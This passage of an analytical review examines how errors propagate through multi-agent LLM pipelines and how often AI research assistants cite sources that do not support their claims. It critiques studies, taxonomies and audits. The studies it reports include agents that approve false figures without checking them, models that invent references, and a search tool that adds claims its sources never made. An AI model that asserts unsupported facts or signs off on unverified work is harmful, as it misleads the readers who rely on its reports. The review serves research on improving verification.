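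This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers fixed their plan for the main statistical tests only after seeing the accuracy curves. Differences of 60 points are too large for that to matter much. A greater limitation is that the task was mathematics, where the problem contains everything needed to answer it. Re-grounding a drafting stage in a research question alone would not help it correct a wrong figure, because the correct figure is in the paper or the results file.

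### One false cost figure in a four-agent report

Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball* tested a report-writing pipeline in which researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents answered 140 questions about companies' financial filings. Before the researcher's extracted figures reached the analyst, software altered 346 of them, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

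In the paper's example, described earlier, the researcher's notes give a cost figure of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. At that stage, anyone with the accounts could find the error by looking up one number. Once the analyst has used the figure to compute an 8.3% increase, a checker has to find the numbers behind the percentage and repeat the calculation. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so with the correct figure, costs would have fallen by about 4%.

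The writer adds the explanation that the company "faced significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents and can check only whether the report is internally consistent, approves the draft as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The report now contains a wrong number, a wrong trend and a cause for something that did not happen. Correcting only the number would leave the other two errors in place.

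Singh and Pawar measured how detectable such errors are by running two checkers on each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which judged the output without access to the correct values. The other was a program that compared numbers with the reference answers, the evidence and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
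| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell by 21.1 points from the first output to the last, mostly before the reviewer began. The reviewer changed little, so the errors stayed about as visible. In the final reports, neither checker detected 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar say that every error was detectable at the start, but the two checkers together missed about eight in the researcher's output and caught them only later.

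These rates probably combine errors that became harder to recognise with errors that disappeared. All 346 errors stay in the denominator at every stage, so a false figure that the writer left out appears to count as undetected. This group could be large. In a separate run of the pipeline with no checks, 92.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's output, but only 65.9% were in the writer's. A narrative of 300–500 words has no room for every number, and omissions remove some errors as well as qualifiers. An omitted figure can still do harm if a percentage or conclusion based on it stays in the text.

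A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Five models detected between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors in the researcher's output. The four models with a breakdown caught 71–98% of the altered percentages, which were often implausible, but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 13% too high looks plausible, so a judge with no access to the accounts has little reason to question it.

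### Was it the timing of the checks?

A boundary check tests an artifact before the next stage uses it. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline running on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one with no checks, one with a check after the reviewer, and one with boundary checks after the researcher, analyst and writer. All the checks used the same number-matching program.

| | No check | End check | Boundary checks |
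|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Judged quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies its work at all. But their experiment does not isolate timing, because the boundary check passed an annotated correction to the next agent, while the end check could detect an error but had no agent left to correct it. The end check therefore could not lower the survival rate, and its 2.3-point difference from no check is probably variation between runs. A fair test of timing would let the end check return its findings to the writer for correction.

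The quality scores support this reading. Reports with an end check scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check, even though the end check changed nothing in them. Singh and Pawar report a fall of 0.51 with boundary checks, but they measure it from the end-check version, so part of it is noise. Measured from the version with no check, the fall is 0.23. Some of this may be real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a figure, the wrong value disappeared but the correct one never replaced it, leaving a gap in the report. The quality judge also could not see the correct values, so it could not reward a report for being accurate.

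Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. This precision depends on reference answers, which a research assistant working on an open question does not have. It would have to reopen the sources and check whether the text agrees with them.

The paper also proposes a formula for the share of errors that survive. The checks after the researcher, analyst and writer missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the altered figures, so the predicted survival rate is

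0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B", which the checks failed to match. But the multiplication also requires the checks to miss errors independently. If they did, all three together would have caught 89.4% of the altered figures. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% caught by the first check alone, so the later checks mostly flagged errors the first had already flagged.

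The formula's 10.6% predicts the share of errors that all three checks would miss, but the actual share was 23.1%. Fewer errors survived than were missed, because at least 24 of the 80 missed figures dropped out of the reports without any check flagging them. The formula underestimates misses and ignores these omissions. Because the two mistakes push its prediction in opposite directions, the prediction looks more accurate than it is when compared with the measured survival rate.

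The published 89.3% escape rate for the last check greatly overstates how hard errors are to catch once they are in finished prose. It is a share of all 346 altered figures, but only 24.6% of those were still in the writer's output when that check ran. The check flagged 10.7% of the original 346, or about 43% of the figures it could still have found. By the same calculation, the first check caught about 78% of the figures present and the second about 74%, so errors were still harder to catch after the writer's work.

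The recommendation to put the first check immediately after the researcher is plausible but less certain than it looks. That check flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, yet 70.2% were still present in the analyst's output. The largest improvement came one step later, when the share fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline without checks. The analyst may have ignored many corrections until the second check repeated them. Or it may have mentioned the wrong figure while correcting it, which the program would have counted as survival. A run with only the first check would show how much that check achieves by itself.

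Other evaluations have the same measurement problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents it in a team of travel-planning agents with planted errors. An agent that reports another agent's mistake has to repeat or describe it, so a judge that checks only for contradictions with the facts can count the warning as a new error. A team that catches its mistakes may therefore score worse than one that ignores them.

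### Why the receiver does not recompute

The reviewer in the financial pipeline could not have checked the figure, because it had no source. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a more favourable case, where the receiver could ask questions. They split puzzles such as mazes, family trees and schedules between two copies of a model, so that neither could find the answer alone. The copies could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, pairs lost an average of about 28% of the single agent's score.

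A single agent could handle both the puzzles and the work of combining their two halves. When it received both partial views, still separate, it kept 93–99% of the score it achieved with the complete puzzle. Between 80% and 86% of the loss in score appeared only when two agents had to combine the views through conversation.

Sun and colleagues describe the failures as a four-stage cascade, whose stages are parts of a conversation and not steps of a pipeline:

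- In grounding, each claim comes from information that one of the agents actually has.
- In querying, an agent asks its partner for a specific missing fact.
- In integration, the agents state the combined information before they commit to an answer.
- In re-derivation, the receiving agent works through the answer again before accepting it.

At least two of these were missing in 67% of failed runs. Integration and re-derivation were usually missing together, because an agent cannot recompute a result from combined information that nobody has written down.

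One failed maze is an example of a missing re-derivation. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked where the goal was, and its partner replied with a combined map and a route. The map showed a wall at one square on the route, but the list of checks directly below it described the same square as open. The partner ended the conversation in that message, so the first agent could not follow the route. The mistake could have been found from the text alone, which also contained the evidence against it.

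Recomputing does not help when the information passed on is false. In another maze, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls. Its partner's half of the map showed no walls, so the partner could not recognise the mistake. The partner checked the proposed route step by step and accepted it because it was consistent with the false list. The blind inspector in the mathematics pipeline was in the same position.

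Prompt instructions can close part of the gap. Sun and colleagues added four clauses to the prompt, one for each part of the cascade, which together closed about 38% of it. The clause on re-derivation required the other agent to show its recomputation and ruled out a bare "I agree". Without that clause, the other three closed only about 10%. The agents wrote more in total, but the average number of turns fell from 18.2 to 15.9, so the improvement did not come from additional turns.

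These were two-way conversations about artificial puzzles, but most handoffs in a research pipeline go one way. A drafting agent usually can't ask the note-taker whether the 12% in a note was significant. It can still recompute the figure or reopen the source, and the prompt experiment suggests it is more likely to do so when its instructions require it to show its work instead of giving approval.

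### Errors nobody planted

Planted faults probably make recovery look easier than it is, because they appear regardless of how hard the problem is. A later stage with access to the original problem can often solve it, because the problem was never difficult. Natural errors are more likely where the material is confusing, and a second agent running on the same model may well be confused by it too.

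Liu's chains of note-writing agents provide evidence about natural errors in stronger models. When a note stated one of a world's hidden rules wrongly, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected it in the next note 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 20% and 49%. In the remaining cases, the next note left the rule out. Each agent could have tested the rule by playing. Wrong statements were fairly rare, at 6% of the facts in later notes for Sol and 4% for Astra.

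Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for missed opportunities to correct errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most runs attempted questions that can require web searches and file reading, so they are closer to research than the mathematics pipeline. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error.

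Wang and colleagues included only failed runs, so runs in which an agent noticed and repaired an error were unlikely to be in the sample. The percentages therefore describe how failures unfold and don't measure how often agents catch mistakes. The annotations also came from a language model, with one instance of Claude reading each run. Even so, agents left evidence unused in a large share of the runs, which suggests that more information alone would not have prevented many of these failures.

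Errors can also become more convincing as agents pass them on. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through chains of up to 100 AI retellings and found that hedged language had a half-life of one retelling, while the facts it qualified often persisted. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader did not restore the lost information. A researcher agent's note that costs were "possibly" $71.2 billion might therefore reach the writer as a plain statement.

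How far an error spreads depends on how many agents receive it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answered questions from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2–4 points, while an error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16–27 points. When only one agent has the wrong information, the others can outvote it or work from the correct version, but when the shared text is wrong, no agent has the correct version.

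Re-grounding can correct an error only if the material it returns to doesn't contain that error. In the mathematics experiments, the original problem was always correct, so showing it to more stages could only spread good information. In a research assistant, the shared material is often a set of notes that an earlier agent wrote. If those notes give 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women as MASAI's interim result, every agent that consults them will find the same wrong attribution, and their agreement will look like confirmation. To correct the error, re-grounding has to go back to the trial paper.

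## Do errors really concentrate at the transitions?

Planted errors show how a pipeline handles a mistake, but not where mistakes usually begin. To find that out, researchers classify and count the failures in records of real runs. The share of failures at handoffs ranges from about 3% to 100%, depending on the study and on what counts as a handoff. Much of that spread comes from differences in counting rules. Nearly all the records come from general AI systems that solve problems, write code or answer questions, and few come from AI research assistants.

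### Errors in the messages between agents

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that failures cluster at handoffs. Their annotators went through 824 execution logs and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four types. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong intermediate result passes as true | 36.8% | A student reads a third of a 120-page book, then a quarter of the remainder. The sending agent takes a quarter of the whole book and reports 50 pages left instead of 60. |
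| Data gap: the message omits a necessary detail | 29.1% | A programming task includes an empty string as a test case. The message assumes that the input is never empty, so the resulting code would crash on it. |
| Referential drift: a name or symbol stops meaning the same thing | 27.3% | Tank finds 20 fewer eggs in round two than in round one. The message drops the round numbers and subtracts 20 from Emma's count instead. |
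| Capability gap: the wrong agent has the task | 6.8% | The question is how much a tree has grown. An "economist" agent answers "2 years" instead of 21 metres. |

The annotators examined messages, so every error they counted is at a handoff. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no category for a mistake that never entered a message.

A message can also be faulty because of an error the sending agent made earlier. In the book problem, the sending agent had the whole question but misread it, which is a stage failure. The economist agent likewise answered the wrong question before it sent anything. If these examples are typical, signal corruption and capability gaps, which make up 43.6% of the errors, are mostly stage failures. The programming task is a clearer handoff failure, because the original request contained the empty string and the message ruled it out.

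Lin and colleagues then built AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message before the next agent receives it. AgentAsk decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. In the book problem, it asks whether "one quarter" refers to the remainder, and the sending agent corrects its answer to 60.

The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent frameworks and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 points. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, it rose by 4.40 to 4.69 points (the abstract attributes the 4.69 to AgentAsk). On one framework and one set of mathematics problems, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

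The frameworks started at 78–80% accuracy, so AgentAsk removed about 15–17% of the wrong answers and GPT-5 about 21–23%. Lin and colleagues take these gains as a sign that many failures start at handoffs. However, a question about a message can also make the sender redo its work, as it did in the book problem. The experiments had no multi-agent comparison in which agents spent the same effort rechecking their answers without being asked a question, so they can't show how much of the gain came from fixing handoffs and how much from redoing work.

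A single question from AgentAsk resolved 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of signal corruption errors, but only 58.3% of referential drift errors and 49.5% of capability gaps. An error counted as resolved if AgentAsk did not need to ask again, which is a weaker test than whether the final answer was correct.

### A taxonomy with other places to put an error

An earlier taxonomy, MAST, also has categories for errors outside the messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from seven multi-agent frameworks and more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

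- System design accounts for about 44% of failures. An agent might ignore the task's instructions, for example.
- Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32%. This includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent said.
- Verification and termination account for about 24%. An agent might stop too early or approve a wrong result.

Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 with one another, and a language model acting as annotator reached 0.77 against the experts.

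The two failure modes that most clearly match the definition of a handoff failure, ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%), make up less than 3% of all failures. About a third of failures appear to occur between agents, but the largest part of that third, 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen inside a single agent. Another 7.4% is drifting off the task, and 6.8% is failing to ask for clarification.

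MAST also places some failures that could plausibly count as handoff failures in other categories. For instance, it classes loss of conversation history as a system-design failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that each keep a private context, lists scope distortion under discovery and delegation. Its nearest match in MAST is disobeying the task specification, which is also classed as a system-design failure.

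The percentages also depend on how many labels a run can receive. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST to conversations between small models and allowed several labels for each. Before the training it tested, 67.8% of conversations had inter-agent failures and 88.2% had system-design failures. Comparing the 67.8% with Cemri and colleagues' 32% would wrongly suggest that communication had become twice as bad.

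None of these shares accounts for how many chances each kind of error had to occur. In a pipeline with five stages and four handoffs, 44% of errors would fall at handoffs even if all nine places were equally risky. A system whose agents exchange more messages has more opportunities for inter-agent failure. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that several of MAST's inter-agent failure modes can occur only if the agents communicate. To show that errors concentrate at transitions, a study would need to report failures per handoff and failures per stage.

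### A taxonomy with no handoff stage

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), by contrast, places most failures in iterative execution, the stage in which an agent calls tools, runs code and reacts to the results. The study sorted 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from developers' reports and discussions on GitHub into five stages: the model's training, interpreting the goal, planning, iterative execution and writing the final response. Iterative execution accounted for 65.7% of the records.

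This total combines two sources with very different results. Execution accounted for 77.3% of the GitHub records but only 30.7% of those from papers, where training (30.2%) and planning (24.9%) were almost as common. The combined figure is high mainly because GitHub supplied three quarters of the records. Weighting the two sources equally would lower it to 54%. Developers may be more likely to report a tool call that visibly fails than a poor plan that still produces an answer. Li and colleagues warn against treating either source's shares as real-world failure rates.

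The scheme has no stage for handoffs, so it can't show that they are safe. If the earlier work is correct but the final synthesis is wrong, its coding rules assign the error to the last stage. That would include a draft that misstates accurate notes, which is a handoff failure. The rules also assign a defect to the stage where it entered, if the record shows that, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible, so some planning errors probably count as execution failures.

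Many of the execution failures happen at the boundary between the system and an outside service, rather than between stages. In the largest group of GitHub records, which concerns taking actions during execution, 41% were failures of external tools or interfaces. MAST barely covers these failures. By Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub records belong to types with no MAST counterpart, though they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

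### When the planner gets the blame

The earlier finding that most unrecoverable failures began with the planner also depends on a rule. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, a planner, an executor and a critic answer the same multiple-choice question in turn, and each later agent also sees the earlier answers. When the final answer is wrong, a program assigns the error to one of them:

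- It blames the critic if the executor's answer was right.
- It blames the executor if the planner's answer was right and the executor's was wrong.
- It blames the planner in every other case.

The error is therefore attributed to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the question was too hard for any of them or the critic made a separate mistake. The published planner figures are also error rates for the first answer, not shares of the pipeline's failures. GPT-4o's 11% planning error rate comes from the two pipelines in which it was the planner on coding problems. One of those pipelines, with Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, still got 99.2% of its final answers right.

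This scheme has no handoff category either, but it measures how often an agent turns a correct answer it received into a wrong one. That meets the definition of a handoff failure, and it happened in 0.25% to 1.90% of cases, depending on the model and role. The low rate is weak evidence about pipelines that pass on summaries, because these agents could all see the original question.

Structured handoffs nevertheless improved accuracy. The study compared a simple pipeline with an "accountable" one that validates each agent's output and passes it on in a consistent format. The accountable version did better in 17 of 24 comparisons and worse in 5. The average gain was about 17 points on coding problems, 4 on exam questions and 2 on logic questions.

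The largest gain was 36 points, from 61.4% to 97.6%, in a pipeline with Claude in all three roles on the coding problems. Better handoffs can't explain most of it, because Claude was already more accurate as the planner, which receives nothing from another agent. Its answers in that role were wrong in only 3.9% of coding cases, compared with 46.5% when it worked alone. Something else in the accountable set-up, perhaps the prompt or the answer format, had improved its accuracy before the first handoff.

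A pipeline with Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o as critic gives better evidence. On the coding problems, Gemini alone scored 99.2% and GPT-4o alone 69.3%. The simple pipeline scored 71.7%, so GPT-4o probably replaced many of the correct answers it received with wrong ones of its own, which is a handoff failure. With accountable handoffs, the same models in the same roles scored 98.4%, though part of this gain may come from the set-up, since GPT-4o's own answers also improved.

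### One failure, counted three ways

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning system that produced an itinerary the user did not have time for. The user saw the problem in the final output and traced it back through seven connections between components. The planning agent had overlooked travel time when it divided the task, because its prompt did not tell it to consider such constraints.

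The origin of this failure, where the error entered, is the planning agent. Its point of notice, where someone first saw the error, is the final output. A third location is the point of no return, after which nothing in the pipeline can repair the error. Ma and colleagues don't identify one, but if a scheduling agent were the last component with access to the user's time limit, and later components only formatted the itinerary, the point of no return would be the handoff from scheduling to formatting.

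Counting by origin makes this a planning failure, counting by point of no return makes it an unverified handoff, and counting by point of notice makes it a bad final response. The published schemes would also classify it differently:

| Scheme | Rule | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Earliest action whose correction would rescue the run | Planning agent |
| Lin and colleagues | Type of error in the message | Data gap at the planner's handoff |
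| Cemri and colleagues | Failure mode | System design, or verification if the coder stresses the missing final check |
| Li and colleagues | Stage where the defect entered, or else its first visible sign | Planning if the log shows the cause, otherwise a later stage |
| *Traceability and Accountability* | Earliest wrong answer that no later agent repaired | Planner |

If the planning agent had instead listed the travel times and the scheduling agent had ignored them, the error would be a handoff failure. Ma and colleagues' rule would attribute it to the scheduling agent, Li and colleagues' to execution, and the planner–executor–critic rule to the executor. All three would record a handoff failure as a stage failure. Lin and colleagues' scheme might miss it altogether, because there was nothing wrong with the message.

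Using the same definitions doesn't guarantee agreement about what caused a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that several LLM judges could disagree about the cause even when given the same final responses and correct answers. Locating the cause in an individual run requires other methods, such as correcting one step and rerunning the rest.

### What separates failed runs from successful ones

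These counts don't support Kong and colleagues' claim if it means that most errors arise at handoffs. Lin and colleagues examined only messages, while the schemes in which most failures fall under execution or planning have no category for handoffs. MAST has categories for both, and at most about a third of its failures occur between agents.

The other reading, that the damage comes from errors nobody checks for, has better support. Some of that support comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, in which Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

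| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery and correction | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so counting errors only in failed runs would have made them seem more important than they were. The difference in recovery is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes. The difference in coordination is harder to explain that way. Consensus errors became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers, and later rounds often reinforced a wrong answer.

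Some failures would have remained even with better communication. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did assigning explicit roles.

Ma and colleagues collected 307 failures from ten workflows and identified the component where each error began and the one where the failure appeared. In 68% of cases, these were the same component, so the error did not need to pass through a handoff to do its damage. This suggests a limit on how much damage errors do by travelling. In more than 10% of all the failures, however, the error travelled over 40% of the workflow's length.

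The claim is therefore defensible only as a claim about missed chances to repair errors. Successful runs also contain many errors, and a handoff is one place where a system can catch an error before later work depends on it. It is still unknown how often catching errors at handoffs would save a research report. Only 54 of the 307 failures that Ma and colleagues studied came from deep research workflows, and the published distances do not separate them from failures in travel planning or program repair.

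## How often is a correct source cited for something it does not say, and why?

Citations are more direct evidence of how AI research assistants perform than failure logs are, because anyone can compare a claim with the page cited for it. But a citation can be wrong in at least five ways, and an audit's failure rate depends on which ones the auditors count.

### Five kinds of citation error

An invented reference names a work that does not exist, such as a ten-year follow-up of the MASAI screening trial that nobody has published. This is usually a stage failure, because no earlier stage had a correct reference to pass on. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 14% to 95% of the references they produced were invalid, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models still invent references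 when they can search the web.

An irrelevant source is a real document about something else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names Berlin as Germany's capital but cites a document about the city's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". This is a handoff failure if the search also supplied a document that names the capital, and a stage failure if it did not.

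A cited source may be relevant but not support the specific claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes one such case in a deep research agent. A search tool summarised news pages about a US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and added that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages mentioned this. The note-taking agent attached the pages' addresses to the claim, and the final report repeated it with citations to real articles on the right subject. The handoff failure occurred when the search tool added the claim to its summary, and the two later agents copied the claim accurately.

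A report can also cite the wrong source for a true claim. In another report from that study, a research note gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for two parts of central banks' reserves and cited a World Bank document. The final report kept the figures but cited a different World Bank document. This is a handoff failure, since the note had the right figures with the right source.

A citation can also mix details from two versions of one paper. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites the CiteAudit benchmark for the finding that 11–57% of citations are hallucinated. The version of *CiteAudit* by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) has a different first author from the one listed in that citation, and its main text does not contain the range, which may come from another version or an appendix. An assistant that copied the range from *Cited but Not Verified* and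 the author list from Shi and colleagues' version would produce a mixed citation. This would be a handoff failure if the assistant's notes had kept the versions apart, and a stage failure if the search stage had already merged them.

Evidence of how common version mixing is remains indirect. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that when models cite real papers, they get the title right most often and the DOI, a permanent identifier, least often. Version mixing could explain this, because versions of a paper usually share a title but not an identifier. However, poor memory for long strings of digits would produce the same pattern. Shi and colleagues' checker allows for differences in venue and year between a preprint and the published paper, so it would pass some mixed references.

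Readers can usually catch an invented reference by opening the link, and can catch an irrelevant one by glancing at the page. To find the other errors, they have to read the source for the specific claim, and sometimes read other sources or other versions of the same one.

### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested citations separately for working links, relevance and support for the claim. They gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write reports with inline Markdown citations, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks.

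A conventional parser that uses no language model then extracted the citations. It removes code blocks, maps the document's structure as a tree and recognises several citation styles, including numbered references, footnotes and in-text links. It splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with the URLs cited for it. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that has no citation of its own.

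Each pair of claim and source then went through three pass-or-fail tests:

- The link test passes if the address returns a readable page. Missing pages, timeouts and blocked access count as failures.
- The relevance test passes if an LLM judge finds that the page addresses the same topic as the claim. The judge receives the page's text cut to 5,000 characters.
- The support test, which the researchers call "Fact Check", passes if the judge finds that the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates or is consistent with them. It fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain.

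| Model | Questions with a validly cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
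| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

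For the 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of claims passed the support test. Among these models, GPT-5.4 had the second-widest gap between relevance and support, after GPT-5 Mini. If every page that supports a claim is also relevant to it, 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a relevant page that did not support the claim. The three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a report with valid citations for fewer than half of the questions.

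Small differences between models deserve little weight because each model may have answered only some of the 130 questions. Success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions per model, but they match 25 and 5 out of 30.

Onweller and colleagues also suggest that models that cite more cite less accurately. GPT-5 Mini produced 1,272 cited claims and had the lowest support rate of the frontier models. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that citing less would make citations more accurate.

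A second experiment comes closer to testing this, because it varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, within the same two models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

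As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. The link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so the agents kept finding pages on the right topic.

The average depends heavily on the two ends of the range. Between 10 and 100 calls, support fell by only 9 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude. The researchers give no sample sizes for this experiment, and the percentages at two calls could come from as few as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude. The 16.7% at 150 calls is also hard to reconcile with the main benchmark, where the frontier models made 73 to 211 calls and GPT-5.4 had a support rate of 47.7%.

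Support fell in both models, so deeper searching probably makes citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. However, an agent that has read more may write more detailed claims, which are harder for any one page to support. An experiment that fixed the claims and varied only the number of retrieved pages could separate the two explanations.

### How much does strict scoring add?

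A claim that fails the support test can still be true, although Onweller and colleagues call the pass rate "factual accuracy". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a research note that cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for the claim that PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The release confirms the investment but does not contain the percentage, which came from two other pages. The support test would probably fail this claim as "absent", the same label it gives a fabrication.

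The citation has failed a reader who wants to verify the percentage, so it is reasonable for a measure of citation support to count absent facts as failures. An uncertain verdict is different, because it may result from a badly extracted page or a judge that could not follow the text. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a more informative scheme that distinguishes supported, partly supported and contradicted claims from those with too little material to judge. It would count the PwC claim as partly supported, and it does not count a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

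The scoring is lenient in that a claim can pass if it is merely consistent with the page. It is stricter with a citation at the end of a passage, because the parser pairs that citation with every sentence. A paragraph with four sentences and one citation at the end produces four pairs, and if the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the other three may count as failures. This penalises models that cite once per paragraph, and could account for some of the differences between models.

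The 5,000-character limit could also produce high relevance scores with low support scores. It allows about 800 words, enough for a research paper's abstract and part of its introduction but not for its results. A judge with only this text could see that a MASAI paper is about breast screening but could not find the interval-cancer rate, and would mark the claim "absent" although the paper contains it.

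It is unclear whether this happened. Onweller and colleagues mention the limit only for the relevance test, but their published algorithm passes the same stored page content to both tests. Rerunning the support test on full pages would settle the question, as would checking whether failures are more common for long documents.

The judge is less of a concern. The researchers reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts by hand, although they don't report how often they agreed with it. Failures are also common here, so the judge's errors distort the measured rate less than they would if failures were rare. If 40% of claims are unsupported, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the supported claims, the measured rate is 42%.

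### Audits that use other rules

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, avoided the problem of shortened pages by extracting the full text of each cited page. The study put 303 questions to public search and research tools through the tools' own websites and excluded the roughly 15% of cited pages that would not load. As of August 2025, the share of citations whose page supported the statement ranged from 31.4% for GPT-5 with web search to 79.1% for GPT-5 in deep research mode.

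That range is close to Onweller and colleagues' 39–77%, which suggests that shortened pages are not the main reason for the low scores. The systems, questions and judges all differed, so this is not proof.

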